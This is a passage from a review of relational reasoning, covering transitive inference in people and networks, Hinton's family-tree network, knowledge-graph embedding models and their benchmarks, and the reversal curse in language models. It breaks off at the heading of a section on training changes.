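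Geerts and colleagues used prompts to test large language models. They gave Gemini, Gemma and GPT-5 models rankings of 20 items and asked them to answer only yes or no. Some prompts also suggested imagining the items on a number line, and others suggested a circle. The number line helped more than the circle in every model except the smallest Gemma. The difference was largest when the ranking contradicted real sizes or shuffled them, so that the model had to rely on the prompt. This fits the idea that a linear arrangement supports transitive answers, but it is weaker evidence than the experiments on small networks, because a circle is a misleading hint for a ranking and Geerts and colleagues did not examine whether the prompts changed how the models represented the items internally.

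### Two strategies in one network

In what Russin and colleagues call the geometric strategy, the learner builds a separate ranking for each list in advance, then answers any question with a single comparison of learned positions. If normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ disturbs this comparison, the probability of a correct answer at distance d is Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 3, this is 63% for neighbours and 98% for items six places apart. In the algebraic strategy, the learner works through the premises to reach each answer, which needs no preparation but takes longer for distant pairs.

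In their main experiment, Russin and colleagues gave 40 people 100 training trials on one order of seven pictures, ranked by the preferences of imaginary aliens. Clues showing the order were usually visible during training. In the tests, people showed the usual distance effect for these pictures, answering more accurately when two pictures were further apart in the order. For new pictures shown with clues, accuracy instead fell with distance. Response times also rose with distance for the new pictures but did not clearly change for the familiar ones. Transformers trained from scratch showed the same reversal in accuracy, but the researchers had first trained them to write out reasoning steps on many other lists. The result shows that one network can hold both strategies, but it is little evidence of whether a network would discover the algebraic one unaided.

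The language models had no such training, yet 15 of 18 also showed the reversal. Each list had 11 items, and the questions used only the middle seven, which left out the easy items at the ends.

The models gave these answers directly, without written reasoning, so the reversal can't show that they wrote out one inference after another. Russin and colleagues suggest that a transformer's limited number of layers restricts how many links it can follow before it answers, or that a method for following long chains all at once is hard to learn. They also note that earlier studies found the ordinary distance effect in language models with the premises in the prompt. Their evidence for step-by-step reasoning comes from the tests with written reasoning and with disabled attention heads.

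The two strategies can also conflict. Russin and colleagues gave 99 people statements that ordered nine animals by weight. When the statements matched the real order, accuracy rose with distance, and when the statements shuffled it, accuracy fell. They also tested language models on prompts that agreed with a real ranking, such as the populations of US states, and on prompts that reversed it. In 81 of 110 combinations of model and topic, the models did better on the prompts that agreed with the real ranking when they answered without written reasoning. More reasoning improved accuracy on reversed prompts in 98 of the 110.

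Russin and colleagues trained small transformers on 100 orderings of the same items and varied how much more often some orderings appeared than others. When a few orderings dominated, the networks answered well from memory but poorly on new lists. When all the orderings were about equally common, the networks did well on new lists but poorly from memory. In a broad range between these extremes, the same networks did well on both.

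The strategies may compete during learning. In an earlier experiment, 11 people learned a list after taking midazolam, a drug that temporarily impairs explicit memory, and later did better on unseen pairs than people who had not taken it. Russin and colleagues mimicked this by disabling two premise-reading heads in each small transformer while it learned a list. The networks became more accurate on unseen pairs from that list and less accurate on new lists. The human result comes from very few people (p = 0.03), but the network result makes sense because, if reasoning from the prompt already gives the right answers during training, little error remains to train the ranking into the weights.

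### Is reading off a rank a deduction?

Deducing "A is taller than C" from "A is taller than B" and "B is taller than C" relies on the fact that "taller than" is transitive. A model that learns to rank the items doesn't need this fact. *Transitive reasoning as linear classification* (2026) trains an ordinary least-squares classifier on neighbouring pairs, with no explicit assumption about order or transitivity. The classifier then chooses correctly on unseen pairs and shows the distance effect. Its outputs for single items form a ranking, and the difference between two outputs determines the winner.

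This is a good reason not to treat success on the task as proof of logical reasoning. A rank learner would also rank A above C if the relation were "beat in last week's match", which isn't transitive. Cheng and Lippl cite an extreme case in which animals came to rank items even though the feedback was completely random and so gave them no premises from which to deduce a ranking.

Rank learners do more than track which items have earned the most rewards. In *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017) gave macaques and people a long run of trials with F and G before they learned the whole seven-item list. Choosing F always earned a reward, so a learner that tallied rewards should have overvalued it. The macaques learned the list without disruption, and people quickly lost a brief bias towards F. Jensen and colleagues conclude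 that the subjects represented the task as a list. The rank learner in Lippl and colleagues' theory would also avoid overvaluing F, because once it fits every pair exactly, repeating F with G doesn't change the ranks. The experiment is therefore evidence against tallying rewards, but it doesn't show whether the subjects used a ranking or deduction.

One could also argue that using ranks is a kind of deduction. If the ranks satisfy every premise and the relation is a linear order, any answer read from them must be true. A person who solves a puzzle about heights by drawing dots on a line is reasoning validly, partly by using the drawing. But that person chose a line because heights can be ordered. The additive network can only use ranks, so its answers are transitive whether or not the relation is.

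The list with an exception could distinguish following the premises from reading ranks more clearly than distance does. A learner that follows the premises can get from C to G through D, E and F, but no chain leads from G back to C. The loop gives contradictory results for D, E and F, but it doesn't affect the comparison between C and G. A learner that reads ranks may still put G above C. That error would be evidence of ranks, but a correct answer would fit either strategy, since a sufficiently additive network also gets the pair right.

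Russin and colleagues compare only the algebraic strategy to classical deduction, and they treat a reversed distance effect as the sign of that strategy. They know of no nonhuman animal that has shown this reversal. But animals normally learn a list over many trials and are then tested on the same items, and people also show the ordinary distance effect under these conditions.

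## Family trees and knowledge graphs

A ranked list contains only one relation. Most facts about people involve several relations that constrain one another. For example, anyone who knows who Colin's parents and their sisters are can name some of his aunts. These relations also come in inverse pairs, like "husband" and "wife", which a ranked list can't test.

### Two families of twelve

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) drew two family trees of 12 people each, one English and one Italian, with the same shape. Twelve relationships, from "father" to "niece", gave 104 questions such as "Who is Colin's aunt?". Hinton trained a network on 100 of them and held out four. The input had one unit for each person and one for each relationship, so it did not show which people were similar. Six units then recoded the person and another six recoded the relationship. Further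 layers combined the two codes and switched on the output unit for the right person, or for both aunts if there were two.

After 1,500 passes through the training questions, the network answered all of them correctly. Hinton ran the procedure twice, starting from different random weights. The network got all four held-out questions right in one run and three in the other. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) report four out of four in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*.

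The hidden units reveal more about what the network learned than the score does. One of the six person units mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded the person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Most of the other units did not encode nationality, so each English person had nearly the same code as their Italian counterpart, and what the network learned about one family tended to apply to the other. On the held-out questions, the network also slightly activated the correct person's counterpart in the other family. None of the six units encoded sex, probably because each relationship word already determines the sex of the answer.

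These features allow what Hinton calls micro-inferences. For example, if the person is in the oldest generation and the relationship is "husband", the answer is also in the oldest generation. Similar inferences about nationality and branch narrow the choice further.

With only four test questions, a network that could answer just 70% of such questions would get all four right about a quarter of the time. The training data also contained many facts related to the held-out questions. If the missing question was "Who is Colin's mother?", the network could still learn who Victoria's son was, who Charlotte's mother was, and who the mother of Colin's Italian counterpart was. A right answer might therefore come from an inverse, a sibling or an analogy between the families. Hinton did not claim that the 100 facts implied the other four. Such a claim would need a general theory of how to generalise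 from examples, and Hinton knew of none.

### Relations as geometry

Like Hinton's family-tree data, a knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (Obama, nationality, USA). Large knowledge graphs contain millions of facts but still have gaps. Researchers predict the missing facts with embedding models, which learn a vector for each entity and relation and combine these vectors with a fixed scoring rule. The scoring rule determines which patterns a model can represent.

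TransE, which Antoine Bordes and colleagues introduced in 2013, represents a relation as a vector that is added to the head's vector to reach the tail's. A triple fits perfectly if h + r = t, where h, r and t are the vectors of the head, relation and tail. If the relation is symmetric, t + r = h must hold too. Adding the two equations gives 2r = 0, so r is zero and h equals t. TransE can therefore fit a marriage perfectly only if it puts both spouses at the same point. Inverses are easier, because the vector for "child of" can be the negative of the vector for "parent of". To compose two relations, the model adds their vectors.

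DistMult multiplies the three vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, so the score is Σ hᵢrᵢtᵢ. Swapping h and t leaves this sum unchanged, so DistMult treats every relation as symmetric and gives "Ann is older than Ben" the same score as "Ben is older than Ann". *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* (2016) shows the effect in data from WordNet, a database of relations between words. DistMult gave "hypernym" (a more general word) and its inverse "hyponym" nearly the same vector, so its scores could show that two words were related but not which was more general.

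ComplEx, the model proposed in that paper, uses complex numbers and replaces the tail's entries with their conjugates, which flips the sign of their imaginary parts. The score is the real part of Σ hᵢrᵢt̄ᵢ. Swapping head and tail leaves the score unchanged if r is real and reverses the score's sign if r is purely imaginary, which makes the relation antisymmetric. Taking the conjugate of r gives the inverse relation.

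*RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019) again represents relations as movements, but uses rotations. Each entry of r turns the matching entry of h by some angle, and a perfect fit has h∘r = t, where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. A half turn takes Alice to Bob and another takes Bob back to Alice, so spouses can have different positions. The inverse of a relation turns by the same angles in the opposite direction, and composing two relations adds their angles.

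| Model | Symmetric relation | Inverse of r | r₁ followed by r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | r = 0 | −r | r₁ + r₂ |
| DistMult | every r | r itself | no general form |
| ComplEx | r real | conjugate of r | no general form |
| RotatE | every entry +1 or −1 | conjugate of r | r₁∘r₂ |

TransE and RotatE can compose relations, but their additions and rotations give the same result in either order. "Father's mother" and "mother's father" therefore get the same vector, although one is a grandmother and the other a grandfather. If a parent has two sons, a perfect fit in either model also puts both sons at the same point.

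### Why transitivity collapses these models

Suppose r is transitive and holds from A to B and from B to C, so it also holds from A to C. In TransE, going from A to C through B adds r twice, while going directly adds it once, so r + r = r and r must be zero. In RotatE, r∘r = r, so r must be a rotation by zero degrees. *Rot-Pro* (Song, Luo and Huang, 2021) points out that either model then has to put every item in a chain at the same point. Florida, the United States and North America would coincide, and "is located in" would hold in both directions between any two of them.

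Rot-Pro projects the vectors onto a line before rotating them. Projecting a second time changes nothing, which is what transitivity requires. Items in a chain can keep different positions as long as their projections coincide. But coinciding is symmetric, so *HousE* (2022) objects that transitive relations in Rot-Pro must also be symmetric. This suits an equivalence relation such as "has the same birthday as", but not "is located in".

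Training didn't always find even this solution. In some dimensions, Rot-Pro learned a half turn for "is located in". In a chain of four items, half turns put the first and third on one side and the second and fourth on the other. This gets four of the six pairs right and misses first–third and second–fourth. Some of the small matching networks had learned the same arrangement. Restricting the angles largely removed the half turns but interfered with symmetric relations such as marriage, which need them.

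Order, cone and box embeddings avoid the collapse by comparing items instead of moving between them. In all three, the designer supplies the transitivity. In a box embedding, each item is a region. In one dimension, Florida might be the interval from 2 to 3, the United States 1 to 5 and North America 0 to 8. Florida lies inside the United States and the United States inside North America, so Florida must lie inside North America. Two different intervals can't each contain the other, which gives antisymmetry. A cone embedding nests cones in the same way. An order embedding gives each item a point and places A below B if no coordinate of A is larger than the matching coordinate of B. With a single coordinate, this is the ranking from the previous section.

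Boxes don't help if they belong to the relations. Song and colleagues say that BoxE, which gives each relation a set of boxes and each item a point, can't express transitivity. *Knowledge Graph Embeddings with Representing Relations as Annular Sectors* (2025) gives each relation a head region and a tail region, which are identical for a symmetric relation and don't overlap for an antisymmetric one. If every person has one fixed position, non-overlapping regions would prevent anyone from being both a parent and a child.

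### Tests that leaked the inverse

To test an embedding model, researchers hold out some facts and have the model rank all entities as possible answers. The usual measure is mean reciprocal rank, the average of scores that are 1 when the right answer ranks first, 1/2 when it ranks second, and so on. For years the standard datasets were FB15k, from the general database Freebase, and WN18, from WordNet.

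In 2015, Kristina Toutanova and Danqi Chen found a flaw in FB15k. As Sun and colleagues recount, almost 81% of its test facts could be inferred from another fact linking the same two entities, in the same direction or the reverse. WN18 also contained many inverse relations. If training includes "dog is a hyponym of animal", a model can infer the test fact "animal is a hypernym of dog" by reversing the training fact, without any other knowledge of dogs or animals.

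Toutanova and Chen removed the inverse relations to make FB15k-237, cutting the number of relations from 1,345 to 237 and the number of training facts from 483,142 to 272,115. Tim Dettmers and colleagues cut WN18 from 18 relations to 11 to make WN18RR. After these changes, RotatE's score fell from 0.797 to 0.338 on the Freebase data and from 0.949 to 0.476 on WordNet. Sun and colleagues also trained the older models with the same improved method, and on the Freebase data TransE fell from 0.735 to 0.332 and ComplEx from 0.780 to 0.319. The three models therefore scored almost the same on FB15k-237, despite the differences in what they can represent.

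The leak makes FB15k a poor test of longer inferences, but it gives useful evidence about inverses. After training RotatE on WN18, Sun and colleagues examined the angles it had learned for each relation. The angles for "hypernym" and "hyponym" cancelled out in every dimension, and those for the symmetric relation "similar to" were all zero or a half turn. The model allows these patterns but doesn't require them, so it had learned them from the many examples in both directions. It also uses the same vector for a word as head and as tail, so learning a fact in one direction helps determine the reverse fact. Language models later often failed to make this inference.

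A model can also score well without being able to represent direction. DistMult, which can't, reached 0.798 on FB15k. It gives (Obama, nationality, USA) and (USA, nationality, Obama) the same score, but Sun and colleagues explain that countries don't have nationalities, so the reversed fact hardly ever competes with a right answer. This is more convincing than the explanation in *Analysis of the Impact of Negative Sampling on Link Prediction* (2017), which is that the test has too few asymmetric facts. In WN18, where nearly every entity is a word, DistMult scored 0.797 and ComplEx 0.941.

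### Training on corrupted facts

Knowledge graphs usually list only true facts, so researchers create negative examples by replacing the head or tail of a true fact with another entity. For example, (Obama, nationality, USA) might become (Obama, nationality, Peru).

Some of these supposedly false facts are true. Suppose the graph includes the facts that Florida is in the United States and that the United States is in North America, but not that Florida is in North America. If "North America" replaces "United States" in the first fact, the model is trained to reject a true conclusion. The same can happen to any held-out test fact, since it is true but absent from the training data.

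A random replacement seldom produces a true fact that is missing from the graph, because there are thousands of entities to choose from. But most random replacements are so obviously false that the model learns little from them. Sun and colleagues therefore weight negatives in proportion to e^(α × score), so that those the model currently scores highly count more. If α is 1, a candidate that scores three points higher than another gets about 20 times the weight. A model that has begun to infer a missing fact gives it a high score, so this method also penalizes correct inferences more heavily. It still helped on balance, improving a small TransE model from 0.242 to 0.298 on FB15k-237.

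The tests have a similar flaw. They exclude other recorded facts from the competing answers, but they penalize a model for ranking a true, unrecorded answer first.

### Representing a pattern and learning it

A proof that a model can represent a pattern doesn't show that the model will learn it from training. In *On Inductive Abilities of Latent Factor Models for Relational Learning*, Trouillon, Gaussier and colleagues (2017) tested whether models learn such patterns. They generated relations among 50 items and labelled every pair true or false, which avoided false negatives. They trained several models on 80% of the pairs and tested them on a held-out 10%.

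On random symmetric relations, DistMult did well because it can only represent symmetric relations, and TransE did well by setting the relation's vector to zero. On random antisymmetric relations, only ComplEx and RESCAL, which represents each relation as a full matrix, learned to give a reversed pair the opposite label. When a relation was both antisymmetric and transitive, almost every model except DistMult classified the held-out pairs nearly perfectly.

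TransE was among them. It can't represent such a relation exactly, but the test only required true pairs to score higher than false ones. If four items are at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line and r is 10, the distance from h + r to t is 9 for the pair (1, 2), 7 for (1, 4) and 11 for (2, 1). The distance is below 10 for every pair in the right direction and above 10 for every reversed pair. No triple fits perfectly, but the scores are transitive because they depend on differences in rank.

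The training data for these models included most of the pairs in each relation. When Trouillon and colleagues trained them on five relations together, using only 10% of the pairs, the best model scored 10 points lower than a program that applied the logical rules.

Song and colleagues tested transitivity on real data, using the "is located in" facts of the knowledge graph YAGO3-10. They derived new test facts by applying transitivity at least twice. Even though Rot-Pro was designed for transitivity, it ranked the right answer first for only 34% of these facts, compared with 35% for BoxE. It ranked the right answer in the top ten for 63%, compared with 44% for BoxE.

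### From four families to a fifth

Trouillon and colleagues also built a larger version of Hinton's problem, with five separate families of 23 people and 17 relationships. The facts about mothers, fathers, sons and daughters are enough to work out the other 13 relationships. When the researchers trained models on a random 80% of all facts, ComplEx and RESCAL predicted the rest almost perfectly. In the hardest test, the models were trained on every fact about four families but only the parent and child facts about the fifth. All of them failed to predict the fifth family's other relationships, although RESCAL and TransE did better than the others.

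Trouillon and colleagues attribute the failure to each person having a separate vector. Nothing in training pushes the vectors of mothers in the fifth family to resemble those of mothers in the other four. A mother's vector only has to fit the facts about her, and many vectors that fit them lead to wrong predictions about her grandchildren. Training on additional complete families doesn't narrow the choice. Hinton's network had to fit both families through the same few hidden units, which favored reusing features, but its training also included nearly every fact about both families.

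Kim and Kim (2026) describe what looks like the opposite problem in *Pattern Over-Generalization of Knowledge Graph Embedding*. They argue that models such as TransE and RotatE apply a pattern learned from one example to every entity. Suppose Ann admires Ben and Ben admires Ann. If RotatE fits both facts perfectly, then h∘r∘r = h, so each entry of r must be a half turn or no turn. In the model, all admiration is then mutual, although real admiration often isn't.

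Many patterns in knowledge graphs have very few examples. Kim and Kim counted 5,873 cases in FB15k-237 where two chained relations sometimes match a third, and 65% of these had at most ten examples. One of the rare patterns is the rule that if a film's writer acts in another film, the second film is a prequel to the first. The model PairRE learned relation vectors that almost exactly satisfied both this rule and the much more sensible rule that people have the nationality of the country where they were born.

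The two findings are compatible because Kim and Kim's argument assumes a perfect fit. If TransE satisfied every equation exactly, "grandmother" would equal "mother" plus "mother", and the rule would hold in the fifth family too. But TransE can't fit these families exactly without putting all three children of a couple at the same point. If the fit is only approximate, the rule can fail for the fifth family's vectors. How far an embedding model generalises therefore depends on both its scoring rule and how closely it fits its training facts.

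Kim and Kim's remedy, PogRE, uses richer transformations so that a pattern extends to all entities only gradually. The pattern is guaranteed to apply to every entity once training includes it for d + 1 entities with linearly independent vectors, where d is the number of dimensions. That means 1,501 entities on FB15k-237, where only 111 of the 5,873 patterns have more than 1,000 examples. PogRE scored 0.369 on this dataset, and RotatE scored 0.338. Kim and Kim acknowledge that frequency is an imperfect guide, since a rule can be rare in the data and still always true.

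### Entities unseen in training

An ordinary embedding model can't answer questions about a new person, because it has no vector for them. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, consider this a basic limit of any network that fits a separate vector for each entity. Such a network can't apply a rule about everyone to someone who wasn't in its training data.

Inductive link prediction is meant to overcome this limit. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* (2026) describes computing an entity's vector either from the facts around it or from its name and description. Suppose the graph already includes the fact that Eve's mother is Fay, and a new person, Dana, is added with Eve as her mother. A network that has learned that a mother's mother is a grandmother can identify Fay as Dana's grandmother without a trained vector for Dana. Graph neural networks, which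 pass information along the links between entities, can work this way. The CLUTRR benchmark tests the same kind of kinship rule on written stories about new people.

*Neural Structural Reasoner* (Jia, Pan and Ji, 2026) takes a more explicit approach. The system stores every fact together with its inverse, then looks for chains of two relations that lead to the same entity as a single relation. The link between a fact and its inverse is therefore built in, but the system has to find the compositions. On FB15k-237 it scored 0.365, compared with 0.337 for RotatE and 0.511 for NBFNet, a graph neural network. On YAGO3-10 it scored 0.589, compared with 0.495 for NBFNet and 0.181 for RotatE. Kim and Kim list 0.495 for RotatE on the same dataset, so the RotatE model in this comparison may have been poorly trained.

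NBFNet's lead on FB15k-237 suggests that following links can work better than fitting a vector to each entity, even for entities seen in training. But these benchmarks test only such entities, so the scores don't measure transfer to new ones. A fairer test of transfer would repeat the fifth-family experiment with a graph neural network, adding the new family's parent and child facts only after training.

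## Language models that learn "A is B" and miss "B is A"

An embedding model such as RotatE links the two directions of a fact through shared vectors, but a language model has no such built-in link. It is trained only to predict the next token, from left to right, in sentences that put one name before the other. If the training text always puts Alice before her husband Bob, the model gets no direct training in naming Alice when asked who Bob's wife is.

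In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models that learn "A is B" also infer "B is A". The models failed to retrieve A when asked about B, and the researchers called this failure the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) defines the curse for any relation R, not only "is", as handling "a R b" well but having trouble with the same fact stated through the inverse of R.

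### Invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent people and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time", so that the facts would be new to the models. They wrote 30 facts with the name first and another 30 with the description first. Each fact came in 30 wordings that kept its order. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that a model could learn that such facts can be reversed. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on all of these facts and asked about the one-order facts in new wordings.

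The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, named the right person 96.7% of the time when the training text put the description first. When the training text put the name first, it gave the right description 50.0% of the time, partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word. When the questions reversed the training order, the scores were 0.1% and 0.0%, respectively. Picking one of the 30 names at random would have been right 3.3% of the time.

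A model could score zero and still have learned something, if the right name had become more probable without becoming the most probable. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same data. Across 12 training runs with four sizes of model, they found no statistically significant difference. In 11 of the 12 runs, the right name was on average slightly less probable than the random one.

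Changing the learning rate or batch size didn't help the models generalise to the reverse order, and neither did using larger models or a different model family, Llama. The paraphrases and the 30 facts stated in both orders were also meant to help. A larger dataset of 40,000 documents still left the reverse score at zero.

Another experiment used instructions instead of facts. Some models were trained on instructions that put the question first ("Answer this question with that answer"), and others on instructions that put the answer first ("Answer with this when you see that question"). The researchers included worked examples for 1,000 of the 1,100 question-answer pairs and tested the models on the other 100. Llama models scored above 80% when the question came first and below 7% when the answer came first, a score Berglund and colleagues attribute to chance. These instructions don't state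 that two things are identical, so the failure can't come from a misreading of "is".

The same models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, but not when they had to recall it from training. Given the fact and three worked examples, every size of GPT-3 reversed it correctly at least 96% of the time. Very small models may fail even when the fact is in the prompt. In *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025), GPT-2 was given a sentence about a father and son and still preferred a wrong name when completing the inverse statement, while the larger Mistral-7B did better.

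### Real parents

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they asked for the child in each pair, GPT-4 answered correctly only 33% of the time, even though they counted a success if any of ten attempts was right. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (Wu, Yang and Wang, 2023) gives a similar example with the mathematician Leonhard Euler and his mother, Marguerite Brucker.

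This is the paper's best-known result and its weakest evidence. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on, so outsiders can't tell which pairs it saw in only one order. The test also used only pairs for which GPT-4 could name the parent. That selection alone would make a model with equally patchy knowledge in both directions do worse on the reverse question. GPT-4 may also have learned to avoid giving out information about private individuals. Llama models without that kind of training showed the same gap, and their answers weren't used to select the pairs. This makes the result more believable, but it doesn't show what was in the training text.

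### Models trained from scratch

The celebrity experiment used fine-tuning to add a few dozen facts to a model that had already finished its main training, which may be a poor way to teach facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name and then gave a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. For half of the people, the training also included reverse questions, which described a person and asked for the name. Allen-Zhu and Li then tested the models on the other half.

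Accuracy stayed near zero even when each person had five biographies in different wordings with the sentences shuffled, and when the dataset grew to five million people. It was still near zero when the question gave every detail about the person and asked only for a first name. Accuracy rose only when Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote the biographies so that some of the details came before the name.

In the matching experiments of the 1990s, networks appeared to learn from other sets of items how to complete a new set. Berglund and colleagues' 30 two-way facts might have been too few for that, but the reverse questions about 50,000 people were not enough either.

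Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence, it produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. They offer this only as an illustration, since they could not control GPT-4's training. With Bible verses, GPT-4 could find the preceding verse by writing out the given verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. This works because verse numbers appear both before and after the verses in online text, so the model can recall the number from the verse and the verse from the number.

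### Tracing an answer to its training text

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used influence functions to estimate how much adding a particular text to the training data would change the probability of a particular answer. They studied the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with the invented answer "Zorald Pfaff". Training sentences that mentioned the office before the name had a strong influence, even when reworded. Sentences that mentioned the name first had much less. Removing the office from those sentences did not change their influence, so what little they had came from the name alone.

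The effect extends to translation. For an English-to-Mandarin translation prompt, one training text with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116 in a model with 52 billion parameters. Putting each Mandarin sentence before its English version cut this to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for a text with only the Mandarin.

Influence functions estimate the effects of small changes around a finished model. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss some ways a model might learn to generalise across word orders over a whole training run. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment covers that gap, since their models completed training and still failed.

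### The training signal

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, trace the failure to the weights that each example changes. Their simplest case is a model that reads one token and predicts the next. Suppose that there are M tokens and that the model stores a number Θ_ij for every ordered pair, its score for token j after token i. The probability it gives to j is

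p(j | i) = exp(Θ_ij) / Σ_k exp(Θ_ik).

Only row i of the table appears in this formula, so training on "i, then j" raises Θ_ij, lowers the other entries in row i and doesn't change any other row. Predicting the reverse, which token follows j, depends on row j, so training doesn't affect it. With 800 tokens and all scores starting at zero, both directions begin at a probability of 1/800. Training moves the forward probability towards 1, while the reverse probability stays at 1/800.

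This model is again the lookup table, which lacks the shared weights that might help a real network do better. Zhu, Huang and colleagues prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer, under simplifying assumptions that include starting from zero weights. The probability of each trained fact approaches 1, while the probability of a reversed fact never exceeds 1/M. The result holds even when the training data include other pairs in both directions, which give the model plenty of evidence that the two relations are inverses.

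They also trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 in only one. The network learned its training sentences almost perfectly, but on the untrained direction of the 60 pairs it did no better than a uniform guess. The weights from the first item to the second grew large, while those from the second to the first stayed near zero. Trouillon and colleagues' embedding models failed on the fifth family for a similar reason.

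Grosse and colleagues suggest that the lower layers of a deep network process the words the model has already read, while the upper layers work out the words it is about to produce. On this account, training on "George Washington was the first President of the United States" changes how the lower layers represent Washington and how the upper layers predict the office. To answer a question that mentions the office and asks for the name, the model needs the lower layers to represent the office and the upper layers to predict Washington. Unless the layers share weights, learning one direction does not directly teach the model the other.

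So networks miss the reverse because training on one direction doesn't require them to learn the other, not because they can't represent a fact in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) supports this account. Its models answered reversed questions only when training made them predict the first item as well as the second, and even then they seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. The next section explains how such training works and why it sometimes transfers further than the objective alone would suggest.

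### Does the model understand the inverse?

A model that can't name Bob's wife might not have learned that "wife" is the inverse of "husband", or it might know this but be unable to get from Bob to Alice. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*. They trained small GPT-style models on statements about invented people, with many family relations and friendships stated in both directions. For other people, they stated only one direction, such as "A is the father of B", and then asked who the son of A is.

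This question requires the inverse relation but keeps the names in their original order, with A in the question and B as the answer. In suitable conditions, the models answered more than 95% of such questions correctly. When the researchers also reversed the order of the names, accuracy fell substantially. Training on both orders reduced the problem, and a diffusion model, which does not generate text from left to right, did not have it. Zhu, Liu and colleagues conclude that the failures result mainly from the order of the names, not from a failure to learn the relation.

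I would put less weight on the 95% than on the comparison of orders.

The models had seen only five facts about each small group of people, so they could often have answered correctly by naming whoever came after A in the text. Some of the models that passed this test also scored near zero at applying the same inverse to new people in a prompt, which a model that had learned how "father" and "son" relate in general should be able to do. The drop on reversed names remains however one interprets the 95%.

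### Which reversals are valid

A common objection is that "A is B" often doesn't imply "B is A". For example, a model that learns "John is tall" shouldn't also learn "tall is John". Zhu, Huang and colleagues use this example to explain why training shouldn't simply treat both directions alike. The question "Who is tall?" does make sense, but it has billions of right answers, so learning that John is tall should barely raise the probability that the model answers "John".

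The reversal is a fair test only if B identifies A. Wu and colleagues state this assumption, and Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, use "A is B" to mean any fact that determines the answer to the reverse question. Berglund and colleagues wrote each invented description to fit one person. Their questions about parents are more ambiguous, because a mother may have several children, so they asked GPT-4 each question ten times. Some of Allen-Zhu and Li's questions are ambiguous too. They drew birth dates for 100,000 people from 67,200 possibilities, so about 1.5 people share each date on average. But the models also failed on questions that gave a full set of details, which almost certainly identifies one person.

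Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, object more broadly to testing language models with logical rules. "Anne is more cheerful than Bob" implies that Bob is less cheerful than Anne, but "Anne is more cheerful than careful" can't be reversed in the same way. They think a model's failure to follow such rules may reflect how language works. This is a good reason not to build tests by swapping words mechanically, but a model that has learned who composed a piece of music should still be able to name the composer when asked.

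Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle have inferred the reversed fact and still not produce it, because language models learn to predict what people write rather than what is true. They reply that people often state a fact in both orders, so a good predictor of text should also give the reversed sentence a higher probability after encountering the original.

### People also remember in one direction

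Most people recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, and psychologists have found that backward recall is generally harder. Berglund and colleagues cite work by Li and Lewandowsky in which changing the visual and spatial features of the study material affected backward recall but not forward recall. This suggests that the two may rely on different mechanisms. They also cite research in which other primates often failed to apply what they had learned in one temporal order to the reverse order.

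But they know of no human result as stark as the models' complete failure to generalise. Navarro and Wasserman's participants matched items in the untrained direction, although they only had to choose from a few options, which is easier than recalling a name. The closest equivalent test for a model is whether it favours the right name over a random one, and GPT-3 failed that too. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on Chinese idioms and poems. It mostly failed reverse questions that they believe many high-school graduates could answer. To compare people and models directly, researchers would teach people about the invented celebrities, wait until they had to rely on memory, and then question them in both directions.

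### Newer models and facts common in both orders

The failure has continued to appear in controlled tests. Wu and colleagues report that Llama 3 also scored near zero on the invented celebrities. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a billion-parameter model on facts in one direction and again got near-zero accuracy in reverse. A change to the training data raised that accuracy to 50%. These experiments test how models learn new facts, not how many reversed questions about the real world the largest models of 2026 can answer.

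Whether a model can answer a reversed question about a real fact depends largely on how often people write that fact down. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explains that the curse survives training on trillions of tokens because a few facts are extremely common and a great many are rare. Suppose that one mention in ten puts the parent before the child. A pair with 100 independent mentions will almost certainly appear in both orders, but a pair with only five has a 59% chance of never appearing with the parent first. More text therefore lets a model answer more reversed questions without making it any better at inferring the answers.

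A correct answer about a famous pair is therefore weak evidence that a model inferred it. "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" is now an especially poor test, because Berglund and colleagues published the question and its answer in 2023, and later discussions of their example may also put her name before his.

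## Training changes that make reversed facts follow

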